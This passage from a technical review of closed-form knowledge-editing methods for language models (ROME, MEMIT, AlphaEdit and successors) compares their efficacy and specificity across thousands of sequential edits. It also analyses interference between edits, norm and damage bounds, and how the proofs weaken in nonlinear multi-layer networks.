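Liu, Liu and Li then compared the methods on longer sequences of single edits. They gave every method protection for earlier edits and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact in percent.

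| Method | Llama-3-8B, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | GPT-J, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT kept working through more edits than AlphaEdit, the method designed to replace it. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit lasted longer, and BetaEdit's additions improved on it by less than a point at 5,000 edits. So leakage ruins models at different rates, and nobody has explained the difference between these two.

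The repair is also incomplete. On Llama-3-8B, removing either the penalty or the extended projector returned efficacy at 5,000 edits to zero, so controlling the leak isn't sufficient on its own. Even with both, BetaEdit's specificity at 10,000 edits was 10.2%, compared with 21.8% for the unedited model. Liu, Liu and Li prove that protecting earlier edits keeps the total weight change smaller, but they assume that no two edits change the weights in opposing directions. They note that several edits to the same subject are a common exception.

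### A projector that removes almost nothing

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Llama-3-8B only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions exceed the default cutoff and are removed by the projector. The projector is therefore almost the identity matrix, and multiplying by it leaves most updates nearly unchanged. The paper reports the same result for the other models edited.

They then switched off only the projector. Across most of the range of β they tried, efficacy, generalization and specificity were almost the same with and without it. Replacing P with the identity turns AlphaEdit's formula for a single edit into rkᵀ/(β + kᵀk). This adds a size penalty to the formula that ignores the preserved keys, which did the most damage in the 2×2 example. If the penalized version still does little harm to unrelated facts, it is probably because their keys already have little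 in common with the edit key.

The size penalty, by contrast, was essential. When Yang, Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.00001 to 10, all three scores rose sharply. At the lowest setting, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as edits accumulated, and the projector did not prevent this. From 0.001 upwards, the updates stayed bounded. This fits the bound above, which allows more damage when the change is larger.

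The exact strength of the penalty, β, matters much less once it is large enough. As β varied from 0.001 to 1, the average of the three scores changed by less than two points on each of three models. So the penalty mainly prevents a breakdown, and the results don't suggest that tuning β carefully would improve locality much.

Yang, Fu and colleagues also tried a stricter cutoff, so that the projector P would remove more of the directions that carry old knowledge. Specificity rose, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply. The formula for a single edit explains why. Every direction that P removes also shortens Pk, the part of the edit key that remains available for writing the new fact, because the directions that carry old knowledge overlap with those the edit needs.

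FisherEdit drops the projector and penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to the weight's Fisher information. This is estimated as the average squared gradient of the model's loss on 1,000 exam questions, so the penalty is larger for weights to which the predictions are more sensitive. For a small enough change, the divergence between the whole model's old and new output probabilities is approximately half the sum of the squared weight changes, each multiplied by that weight's Fisher information. This gives FisherEdit a better-motivated penalty than AlphaEdit but no guarantee, because the approximation ignores interactions between weights and its error has no proven bound.

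After about 1,000 CounterFact edits, FisherEdit's average score was only 1.1 to 2.4 points above AlphaEdit's on three models. In the main test on Llama-3-8B, specificity was 75.7% for FisherEdit and 73.3% for AlphaEdit. Over three random orders of the edits, it was 73.9% and 73.8%, and FisherEdit's remaining advantage was in generalization. FisherEdit had a clearer advantage in speed, since estimating the Fisher information took 18 minutes, while preparing AlphaEdit's projectors took 10.8 hours on one graphics card.

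### Why AlphaEdit still scores well

The theorem is still correct for an exact null space, and none of this shows that AlphaEdit is a bad editor. In the original experiments, Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy and 67.9% specificity, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. On GPT-J, the two methods had nearly equal efficacy, but AlphaEdit's specificity was 12 points higher. Llama-3-8B also kept its scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, whereas its scores with the other methods fell towards zero after 2,000.

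Independent tests have mostly confirmed AlphaEdit's lead. In the FisherEdit experiments on Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 99.8% and MEMIT's was 48.0%. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested English edits to Llama-3.1-8B. AlphaEdit scored 97.0% on CounterFact, compared with 50.8% for ROME and 5.2% for MEMIT, but on zsRE AlphaEdit and ROME both scored about 76%.

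The size of AlphaEdit's lead depends heavily on how well the older methods are run. A MEMIT run that succeeds 5% of the time falls far short of the one that stored 10,000 facts in GPT-J. In the BetaEdit comparison, where MEMIT was also set to protect earlier edits, it beat AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit's advantage is in accumulating edits, and it disappears when edits are made separately, as one would expect from ROME's theorem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, averaged efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores for separate edits on Llama-3-8B and got 89.7 for AlphaEdit, 90.8 for ROME and 91.1 for MEMIT.

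Fang and colleagues credit that advantage to the projection, which they describe as a single extra line of code. They added this line to other editors and reported an average gain of 28% in editing scores. But AlphaEdit both adds P to MEMIT's formula and replaces the preserved-key matrix λC with the size penalty βI. The test with the projector switched off separates these two changes, and its results point to the size penalty as the explanation, at least at the default cutoff.

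### The reproduction, longer sequences and newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, June 2026) reran the original experiments with the released code and got similar main scores. After 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 99.25% and generalization was 93.4%. Specificity, which is measured on neighbouring subjects, was 69.0%, compared with 89.5% for the unedited model. Efficacy and specificity were both slightly above the published figures, so the original results also include a loss of about 20 points on neighbouring subjects. AlphaEdit therefore doesn't leave all other knowledge unchanged, although specificity didn't fall on zsRE, where the test questions are more distant.

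Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the quality of the generated text. The released generation function handled prompts of different lengths badly, and replacing it moved the unedited model's scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models' text stayed incoherent. They could not determine whether the editing or another fault in the code was responsible. The scores that did replicate all compare probabilities, and a model can score very well on them even if it no longer writes usable sentences.

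Suresh and Hariharan also extended the sequence to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, efficacy was between 48% and 49% on all four models. Guessing scores about 50% under CounterFact's lenient scoring, so these models had in effect lost their edits. At 10,000 edits, however, efficacy rose to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama-3-8B, while it stayed near 48% on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. The BetaEdit tests make a measurement error at 5,000 edits more plausible, since AlphaEdit scored 95.9% on GPT-J after 5,000 edits under stricter scoring, although those edits were made one at a time.

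The evidence that Llama-3-8B declined is stronger. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, its scores dropped sharply on reading comprehension and on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. General abilities declined gradually, which is still better than the original paper's results for ROME and MEMIT.

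Results varied on newer models. Qwen2.5-3B did better on specificity than any of the original three, dropping only from 84.0% to 80.0%, and efficacy reached 99.8%. On Llama-3.2-1B, efficacy was 91.7%, but specificity fell by 25 points. The method failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, with efficacies of 49% and 45%.

The Phi-3 result is weak evidence against AlphaEdit, because the unedited model already gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost equal probability where only one was right, so something was probably wrong before any edit. The Gemma-2 result is more informative. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the token's vector, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the mathematics of the projection. The rescaling can't break the preservation theorem, because if an edit leaves an output unchanged, the rescaled output is unchanged too. But it can make the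 residual wrong, because the editor calculates what to add to the token's vector and writes that into W, and Gemma-2 then rescales it to something else.

### Other facts about the same subject

CounterFact's specificity score covers neighbouring subjects. Other facts about the edited subject are at greater risk, and even an exact null space would not protect them. As in ROME, the key represents only the subject, so editing who is president of the United States also affects prompts about the country's capital. Adding that key to the preserved keys would block the edit itself, so no choice of P can separate two facts that share a key.

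Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built the FINE-KED benchmark to measure this damage. After each edit, it tests the model on other facts about the same subject that don't depend on the edited one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three levels of similarity between the edited and tested facts.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 65.8 | 87.6 | 80.9 |
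| ROME | 49.5 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| MEMIT | 49.6 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| MEMIT with extra facts about the subject | 49.8 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.4 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| DiKE | 55.0 | 71.3 | 70.6 |

AlphaEdit lost 15 points on Llama-3-8B and 30 on GPT-J, and did worse than MEMIT on two of the three models. Giving MEMIT some other facts about the subject to preserve worked better than AlphaEdit's projection on all three. In the FisherEdit experiments, AlphaEdit's specificity on Olmo-3-7B was also lower when the benchmark tested whether other facts about the edited subject survive, at 33.4% compared with 72.8% on CounterFact. FisherEdit raised the 33.4% only to 42.3%. MEMIT scored 69.9% on the same benchmark, but fewer than half of its edits succeeded, and failed edits are unlikely to damage other facts.

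DiKE, the method that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose, restricts the value instead of the key. They train a small network to split the subject's internal vector into a part that concerns the edited relation and a part that doesn't. The search for the new value then adjusts only the first part. The weight change becomes

(AᵀA + I)⁻¹ΔMEMIT,

where ΔMEMIT is MEMIT's change and A is a matrix from the trained network that picks out the unrelated part. AlphaEdit multiplies Δ by P on the right, which limits the keys that an edit affects. DiKE multiplies on the left, which shrinks the edit in those directions of the output that carry the subject's other facts. It can therefore treat the president and the capital differently even when their keys are identical.

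The quality of the learned split limits the protection. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also leave out the network's activation function when they derive the formula, because including it would make the problem nonlinear. DiKE still lost 10 points on Llama-3-8B and 16 on GPT-J.

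## Guarantees over thousands of successive edits

An optimal edit is optimal only for the matrix it starts from. ROME's theorem minimises the change to the preserved keys, but these don't include the key of the previous edit, so the next edit can overwrite that edit. The theorem limits the damage from each edit but not the total damage from a thousand edits. Researchers have since proved guarantees for whole sequences, on the size of the weights and on the average damage, but both kinds rely on assumptions that a long sequence can violate.

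### How a later edit changes an earlier one

Suppose ROME writes a series of facts with the keys k₁, k₂ and so on. Right after edit j, the matrix returns exactly the wanted value for kⱼ. Every later edit i then adds a share of its own residual rᵢ to that value, according to the formula for shares given earlier. After n edits, the value for kⱼ is off by

Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) rᵢ, summed over i = j+1, …, n, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (kⱼᵀC⁻¹kᵢ) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ).

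Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) call this sum the interference term in *Knowledge in Superposition*. The same expression, summed over all n edits, gives the change to the value of any preserved key. If an edit was needed, its residual is not zero, so a single later edit leaves the earlier value unchanged only if kⱼᵀC⁻¹kᵢ = 0. With several later edits, the value can also stay unchanged if their contributions happen to cancel.

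The condition means that the two keys are orthogonal after whitening, which multiplies every key by C^(−1/2) to even out how large the preserved keys are in different directions. Orthogonality before whitening is neither sufficient nor necessary. In the 2×2 example, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the first edit has the key (1,1). The orthogonal key (1,−1) gives a share of −0.6, while the share is zero for (4,−1), which is not orthogonal to (1,1).

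A second edit now uses the key (1,−1). The original matrix returns (1,−1) for this key, and the edit should change that value to (1,0). But the first edit has already moved it to (1,−2.2), so the residual is (0,2.2) instead of (0,1). ROME writes the second fact exactly, but this subtracts 1.32 from the second coordinate of the first fact's value. The first edit was meant to raise that coordinate from 1 to 3, and it ends up at 1.68.

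Hu and colleagues measured these shares between 128 subjects from CounterFact, in every layer of eleven models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. Every layer had some overlap. Most shares were close to zero, but the distribution had long tails, and larger models had fewer large shares than smaller ones of the same family. In the first layer of GPT-J, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had a share of 1.00, so an edit there that makes French Mayakovsky's native language would do the same for Bukovsky. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a share of 1.00, although different companies make them.

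This overlap does harm mainly because sequential editors don't correct for it. When an editor writes thousands of facts in one batch, their keys overlap just as much, yet the batch works far better than the sequence. Hu and colleagues conclude instead that the overlap is the fundamental reason long sequences of edits fail, and that the interference grows linearly until the model breaks. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a space with 6,400 dimensions has room for only 6,400 mutually orthogonal keys. But shares that average zero partly cancel, and if they are independent, their sum would typically grow with the square root of the number of edits.

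### A sequence that reproduces the joint solution

Liu and colleagues show how to make that correction. They take as their standard the matrix that MEMIT would compute if it received all the edits so far at once, and they derive an update that arrives at this matrix one edit at a time. Let r° = v − W₀k be the residual measured against the original weights W₀. The argument is short:

1. After t edits, define A = λC + Σkᵢkᵢᵀ and B = Σr°ᵢkᵢᵀ. MEMIT's joint solution is Δ = BA⁻¹, so B = ΔA.
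2. A new edit with key k and residual r° changes A to A′ = A + kkᵀ and B to B′ = B + r°kᵀ.
3. Since A = A′ − kkᵀ, the new B′ equals ΔA′ + (r° − Δk)kᵀ.
4. Multiplying by the inverse of A′ gives the new joint solution:

Δ′ = Δ + (r° − Δk)kᵀ(A′)⁻¹.

The editor needs only matrices of fixed size, not a list of past edits. Its update accounts for Δk, the change that earlier edits have already made to the new key's value. Liu and colleagues write the rule for existing editors that penalise changes to past keys in the same form, but without Δk. Editors that ignore history also leave the past keys out of A.

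The table shows the result of applying each rule to the two example edits, with λ = 1 for the three MEMIT rules. The total is the damage plus the squared errors on both new facts, and MEMIT minimises this sum.

| Rule | First fact (from 1, wanted 3) | Second fact (from −1, wanted 0) | Damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, applied twice | 1.68 | 0 | 2.85 | 4.59 |
| MEMIT, ignoring the first edit | 1.56 | −0.74 | 0.69 | 3.32 |
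| MEMIT with a penalty on the past key, without Δk | 1.94 | −1.17 | 0.91 | 3.39 |
| Batch-equivalent update | 1.83 | −0.83 | 1.11 | 3.17 |

The rule without Δk moves the second fact the wrong way because it adds the original residual to a value that the first edit had already lowered. The batch-equivalent update gives exactly the same result as editing both facts together. It is best on the total, though not on every column.

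The rules differ only slightly. Because r° − Δk equals v minus the value that the current weights return, an editor that penalises past keys and aims at a fixed v already computes the joint solution. In practice, editors such as AlphaEdit search for v in the already edited model, so the target depends on earlier edits. The equivalence therefore requires the editor to keep a copy of the original weights and compute every key and target from them.

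### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues also prove upper limits on the size of the edited matrix, measured by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They assume that no key is longer than a constant c and no residual longer than a constant ρ. They also assume that the keys are well spread, meaning that the average of kkᵀ over the edits has no eigenvalue below some α > 0. After t edits, the norm exceeds that of the original matrix by at most

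- tρ/(2√μ) if the editor ignores its history, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the preserved-key matrix;
- (cρ/α)(1 + log t) if it penalises changes to past keys;
- cρ/α if it is batch-equivalent.

The linear limit holds because each edit can add at most ρ/(2√μ), however long its key is, and this bound does not shrink for later edits. With a penalty on past keys, the matrix A grows with every edit, so the s-th edit can add at most cρ/(sα). Summed over t edits, these bounds grow like log t. In the batch-equivalent case, the residuals and the keys each contribute a factor of at most √t and the inverse of A contributes 1/(tα), so t cancels and the limit is constant. After 10,000 edits, the logarithmic limit is about ten times the constant one.

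These are worst-case limits, so they don't show that any editor's norm actually grows at these rates. Liu and colleagues use a one-dimensional example, in which every edit has the same key and residual, to prove that the limits can't be improved. In this example, an editor that ignores its history adds the same amount each time, so its norm grows linearly. But the residual for a repeated key stays the same only if the target keeps moving away as fast as the weights approach it. In real runs, the norm often dropped from one edit to the next, especially on GPT-J.

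The assumption about well-spread keys is harder to accept. Each edit supplies one key, so t edits can cover at most t directions, and in every other direction the average of kkᵀ is zero. The edited matrices in Llama-3-8B take keys with 14,336 entries, so even the longest sequence in the experiments, 10,000 edits, can't satisfy the assumption for any α above zero. The proof of the logarithmic limit applies the assumption from the first edit, when there is only one key.

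A weaker guarantee holds without it. The term λC alone keeps A invertible, and the argument that bounds a single edit also bounds the joint solution by √t·ρ/(2√μ), where μ is now the smallest eigenvalue of λC. This bound grows with the square root of the number of edits, so after 10,000 edits it is 100 times the bound for one edit. An editor that does not account for earlier edits has a linear bound and may reach 10,000 times the bound for one edit.

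The constants c and ρ raise another problem. In one of the runs with a penalty on past keys, the weights exploded at around 6,000 edits, and the edits and the model's general abilities collapsed. Liu and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict the logarithmic limit, because the lengths of keys and residuals can grow with the weights when a model is close to collapse. This is correct, but it means that the limit rules out an explosion only if one hasn't already begun. The batch-equivalent method avoids this problem because its keys and targets come from the original model, so later edits can't enlarge them.

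Some editors shrink each weight change after computing it, for example by setting small entries to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that the growth limit of the original editing rule still holds after this shrinking. In their tests, shrinking delayed collapse by a few hundred edits in a version of AlphaEdit without history.

### Ten thousand edits in practice

The table gives results for the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, with CounterFact edits applied one at a time. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice. MMLU again measures general ability. All figures except the norms are percentages.

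| Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | MMLU | Norm, layer 4 | Norm, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 170 | 177 |
| 2,000 | 97.6 | 53.1 | 10.8 | 72.5 | 177 | 178 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 193 | 183 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 212 | 189 |

The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit does not collapse, which is a large improvement. On Llama-3-8B, it still had 92.5% efficacy after 10,000 edits, while ordinary AlphaEdit had dropped to zero by then in the BetaEdit comparison. Locality scores are low partly because the scoring is strict, since even methods that leave the weights of Llama-3-8B untouched score only about 21.6%. On Qwen3-8B, however, locality still fell by more than a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

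The norm of layer 4 keeps rising, although more slowly, by 7 over the second thousand edits and by 3 over the last. This is compatible with both a constant ceiling and growth like √t, and 10,000 edits are too few to distinguish them. Efficacy falls because the update reproduces the joint solution, which fits each fact less well as the number of facts rises. The guarantee is equivalence to batch editing, so sequential edits can't do better than a batch edit of the same facts.

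The equivalence also holds only in exact arithmetic. A computer rounds every number, and a recursive update carries the rounding errors forward. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of running the method in ordinary 32-bit precision:

| Implementation | Efficacy after 2,000 edits | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Update both the weights and the inverse of A recursively | 95.3 | 81.2 |
| Update the weights recursively, recompute the inverse each time | 96.9 | 88.2 |
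| Recompute Δ = BA⁻¹ from the original weights each time | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| All edits in one batch | 97.6 | 91.3 |

The 91.3% in the main results therefore matches the version that recomputes everything from the original weights. The fully recursive version scored ten points lower, but the reported speed advantage comes from that version. It took about 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, compared with 15 to 28 hours for other closed-form editors.

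The theorem also covers only one layer, or several layers that the editor treats as separate problems, because when MEMIT edits several layers, a change to layer 4 alters the keys that reach layer 5. The main experiments therefore treat the layers as separate problems. Liu and colleagues also tried the usual scheme, in which the layers depend on each other. With targets from the original model, efficacy on CounterFact was 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for the batch. With targets recomputed in the edited model, which the theorem doesn't allow, efficacy was 93.8% on CounterFact and 98.3% on zsRE, where the batch reached 91.3%. So the optimal solution for MEMIT's objective doesn't always give the highest efficacy.

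### A cap on average damage

Limiting the norm does little to protect any particular preserved value, because a small change in an important direction can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. *LyapLock* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the damage to the preserved values directly, requiring that its average over all steps of the sequence, measured from the original model, not exceed a chosen threshold D in the long run.

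Their method borrows a device from the control of communication networks, where an operator has to keep queues short without knowing what traffic will come. LyapLock keeps an imaginary queue that lengthens whenever the damage is above D and shortens when it is below. The length of the queue sets λ, the weight that MEMIT's objective gives to old knowledge. With the settings that Wang and colleagues use, the rule reduces to

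new λ = max(λ + damage/D − 1, 1).

Each step minimises the errors on the new facts and all earlier edits, plus λ times the damage, measured from the original weights. The weight λ starts at 1. If the damage after the first step is twice the threshold D, λ rises to 2, and it keeps rising until the damage falls below D. For one matrix, this gives the joint solution for all edits so far, much as in the work of Liu and colleagues, except that λ adapts instead of staying fixed.

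The proof of the cap adds up the queue rule over T steps, which gives

average damage ≤ D(1 + λ/T),

where λ is its value after the last step. If λ grows more slowly than the number of steps, λ/T goes to zero and the average damage can't stay above D. But the proof takes this slow growth as a premise. It doesn't show that the algorithm achieves it. The derivation of the step-by-step problem also assumes that the damage has some maximum over the whole sequence, which is close to assuming that the model never collapses.

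The premise is doubtful because the derivation covers only the errors on the newest facts, and Wang and colleagues add the errors on all earlier edits afterwards. The added term grows with every step, so λ may have to grow in proportion to keep its influence. If it does, λ/T approaches a positive number, and the average damage can stay above D under the formula. In the experiments, the damage stayed within the threshold over 10,000 edits, which is evidence for the method but doesn't fill the gap in the proof.

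Even a complete proof would give only a limited guarantee. A bound on the average allows individual steps to exceed D, and a small total can still include a large change to one rare fact. No theory connects D with the model's answers. Wang and colleagues set it to 60 times the damage of the first edit for every model. On Llama-3-8B, a stricter factor of 20 gave 84.6% efficacy and 72.5% specificity, while a factor of 100 gave 96.8% and 67.4%, so D now controls the trade-off that λ used to control.

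LyapLock performed well all the same. The table shows results after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, under the dataset's lenient scoring.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Unedited | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| | MEMIT | 49.4 | 48.8 | 51.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 72.6 | 62.0 | 53.0 |
| | LyapLock | 94.6 | 81.7 | 69.0 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
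| | MEMIT | 51.6 | 51.1 | 51.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 89.9 | 75.4 | 58.8 |
| | LyapLock | 99.0 | 88.8 | 68.2 |

Llama-3-8B kept its scores on six language tasks through 20,000 edits, while the other editors had brought them close to zero by 10,000. Specificity on neighbouring subjects still fell by about 20 points, even though the average damage stayed under its cap throughout. The generated text is readable but unreliable. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, Llama-3-8B wrote that her mother tongue was English because she was born in the United States, and then that she grew up speaking Spanish, her mother's language. The model edited with AlphaEdit produced only a string of language names.

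### How many edits a matrix can hold

None of these results gives a sharp number of edits beyond which a model must fail. Exact edits are again limited by the number of entries in a key. Beyond that limit, and usually well before it, errors on some facts are unavoidable. With a soft constraint like MEMIT's, the errors grow gradually, as in the slow decline on Qwen3-8B.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, proposes a far lower budget, under which practitioners should fine-tune Llama-2-7B again after about 13 edits. This budget concerns whether edits can be both local and general, which is a stricter requirement than storing them. The weights can store more than 13 edits, since Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli used MEMIT in their tests to write 256 facts at once into a single layer of the same model.

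### Training after the edits

All the guarantees above assume that only the editor changes the model. In practice, a model's owner may edit it and later fine-tune it for another purpose, and the mathematics of interference suggests that this fine-tuning threatens an edit more than further edits do.

If fine-tuning changes the edited matrix by E, the value of an edited fact with key k changes by Ek. In plain gradient descent, each token of the training text adds to E a multiple of gqᵀ, where q is the token's key and g is the gradient at the matrix's output. This changes the fact's value by a multiple of g(qᵀk), so the effect depends on the ordinary overlap between the two keys. Interference between closed-form edits depends instead on the whitened overlap. On Llama-3-8B, Hu and colleagues found that the angles between whitened keys cluster around 90 degrees, while the angles between the original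 keys show no such tendency. A gradient step therefore lacks the separation between subjects that C⁻¹ gives to a closed-form edit. Optimisers that rescale the gradient change this formula, but they don't whiten the keys either.

Fine-tuning can also erase an edit without changing the edited matrix. If it changes earlier layers, the prompt produces a different key, and the matrix returns only part of the stored change. If it changes later layers, they may no longer turn the stored value into the new answer. A batch-equivalent editor's saved keys and targets were computed from the model before fine-tuning, so the owner has to recompute them and repeat the edits afterwards, or else fine-tune before editing.

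## Why proofs weaken in nonlinear networks, and what whole-network proofs cost

If a closed-form edit is proved to leave a layer's output exactly unchanged for an input, the later layers' outputs are unchanged too. No other kind of layer-level guarantee for these edits carries through the later layers intact. Researchers in software verification have developed proofs about a network's final output, but these hold only for listed inputs or small regions of inputs.

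### Exactly zero and nearly zero

As with an exact null-space edit, if Δk = 0 for the key of every token in a prompt, the model's output stays the same however nonlinear the later layers are.

Every token, including those the model generates, has to satisfy the condition, because attention can carry a change at one token to all later tokens. If only the prompt tokens satisfy it, the first generated token keeps its old probabilities, but its key may then respond to the edit.

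A nearly zero change has no such guarantee. Suppose a later unit computes 100·ReLU(h − 1), where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. At h = 0.95 the unit is off. If an edit raises h by 0.1, the unit switches on and outputs 5, fifty times the original change. The derivative at 0.95 is zero, so an estimate based on it would miss this effect. Token selection adds a final threshold. A tiny change can swap the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and all the text after that may differ.

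Worst-case bounds exist, but they are loose. If each later layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most g, then n layers can multiply it by at most gⁿ. Llama-3-8B has 23 layers after the last one that closed-form editors usually change, so with g = 2 the bound is a factor of about 8 million. If a typical layer multiplied the distance by 1.1, the true factor would be about 9.

When an editor changes several layers, a small error in one layer also weakens the protection in the next, because the keys that reach the next layer are no longer exactly the ones its edit preserves.

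### Two layers that depend on each other

ROME and MEMIT can find Δ with one linear equation because Wk is linear in W, which makes the squared error quadratic. This stops being true once two layers change. In the smallest example, each layer has a single weight:

h₁ = w₁x and h₂ = h₁ + w₂·ReLU(h₁).

With x = w₁ = w₂ = 1, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 2. Suppose an edit should raise h₂ to 4. As long as h₁ is positive, h₂ = w₁(1 + w₂), so the squared error (w₁(1 + w₂) − 4)² contains the term w₁²w₂². Setting the error's derivatives to zero no longer gives linear equations, and infinitely many pairs of weights reach the target.

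An editor could assign half of the missing 2 to each layer and plan the two changes separately. Raising h₁ from 1 to 2 requires w₁ = 2. Raising layer 2's contribution from 1 to 2 also requires w₂ = 2, if h₁ is still at its old value. Together, the changes give h₂ = 2 + 2·2 = 6, an increase of 4 instead of 2. If the editor recalculates after changing layer 1, h₂ is already 4, so it leaves w₂ alone. This avoids the overshoot, but the editor no longer solves for both weights jointly, and a smaller change spread across both would have been enough.

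A Taylor expansion replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current weights, h₂ ≈ 2 + 2Δw₁ + Δw₂. The exact formula also includes the term Δw₁Δw₂. Under the approximation, the smallest change that reaches 4 is Δw₁ = 0.8 and Δw₂ = 0.4, but in the actual network this change overshoots by 0.32. For a target of 2.2, the same calculation misses by only 0.0032. For a target of −1, it misses by 0.8, because it makes w₁ negative, which switches the ReLU off and leaves h₂ at −0.2.

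| Plan | w₁ | w₂ | h₂ (wanted: 4) | Sum of squared weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half each, planned separately | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Half each, recalculated after layer 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Linear approximation | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.32 | 0.8 |
| Smallest exact change | 1.64 | 1.43 | 4 | 0.6 |

Even here, finding the smallest exact change means solving an equation of the fourth degree.

### How MEMIT divides an edit between layers

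MEMIT uses the plan that recalculates. It searches for one target vector at the last edited layer and computes the residual there. On Llama-3-8B, it edits layers 4 to 8, and layer 4 gets a fifth of this residual. The editor then runs the model again and gives layer 5 a quarter of the remaining residual, and so on until layer 8 gets all that remains. It solves a separate linear equation for each layer, on the assumption that the layer's contribution will reach layer 8 unchanged.

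*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out when this assumption holds. A small change δ at one layer becomes approximately Jδ at the last edited layer, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives between the two layers. Jδ points in the same direction as δ only if δ is an eigenvector of J with a positive eigenvalue. There is no particular reason to expect this, because J depends only on the layers in between, while the desired direction also depends on the layers before and after them.

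A weaker condition is enough for some progress. If the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, is positive definite, then δᵀJδ is positive and the arriving change is less than 90 degrees from δ. Liu and colleagues argue from general properties of trained networks that this condition usually holds. It is also plausible in a transformer because each layer adds its output to the incoming vector, which carries the original change forward.

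Measurements on Llama-3-8B support the weaker condition and rule out the stronger one. Across 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, the cosine between the change made at a layer and the change that reached layer 8 was 0.34 from layer 4, 0.41 from layer 5, 0.54 from layer 6 and 0.72 from layer 7. A cosine of 1 would mean the direction was unchanged. If layer 4's step is a fifth as long as the gap and arrives at full length with a cosine of 0.34, it closes only 5% of the gap.

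Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, found nearly the same loss with AlphaEdit, whose changes kept roughly 0.73 of their alignment per layer. They also found a second loss, which occurs before the change leaves its layer. The equation for each layer's change is designed to preserve old knowledge as well as write the new fact, so a layer made only about half of the change assigned to it. Over five layers, this loss alone would leave about 25% of the original gap, and they measured 33%.

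An edit can succeed despite this gap. When Chen and colleagues multiplied all the weight changes by a common factor, a larger factor improved efficacy and generalization but lowered specificity. The overall score was highest at 0.9, which makes the edits slightly weaker. The target vector apparently goes further than the new answer requires. However, the optimizer checked that the model gives the new answer when its internal vector equals the target, and the edited model's vector never does.

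### What the error bound shows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, bound the error caused by dividing the residual. Let R be the residual at the last edited layer L, and R* the residual that a separate search would find for an earlier layer l. Let Q be the part of MEMIT's formula that depends only on the keys. The weight change at layer l then differs from the change computed with R* by at most

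(‖R* − R‖ + (L − l)‖R‖) ‖Q‖.

The factor L − l, which grows steadily with distance from the last layer, makes the second term of the bound much looser than it has to be. Layer l receives R/(L − l + 1), which differs from R by less than ‖R‖, so the term never has to exceed ‖R‖. For layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, 0.8‖R‖ is enough, but the published theorem allows 4‖R‖. Any strong growth in the error with distance must therefore come from ‖R* − R‖, which Li and colleagues found does increase for layers further from the last.

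They also infer from the bound that the error grows with the number of sequential edits. This inference is doubtful because the keys of earlier edits enter Q through a matrix that the formula inverts, so adding keys tends to make Q smaller. A separate experiment did show the error growing, but the bound doesn't explain that growth.

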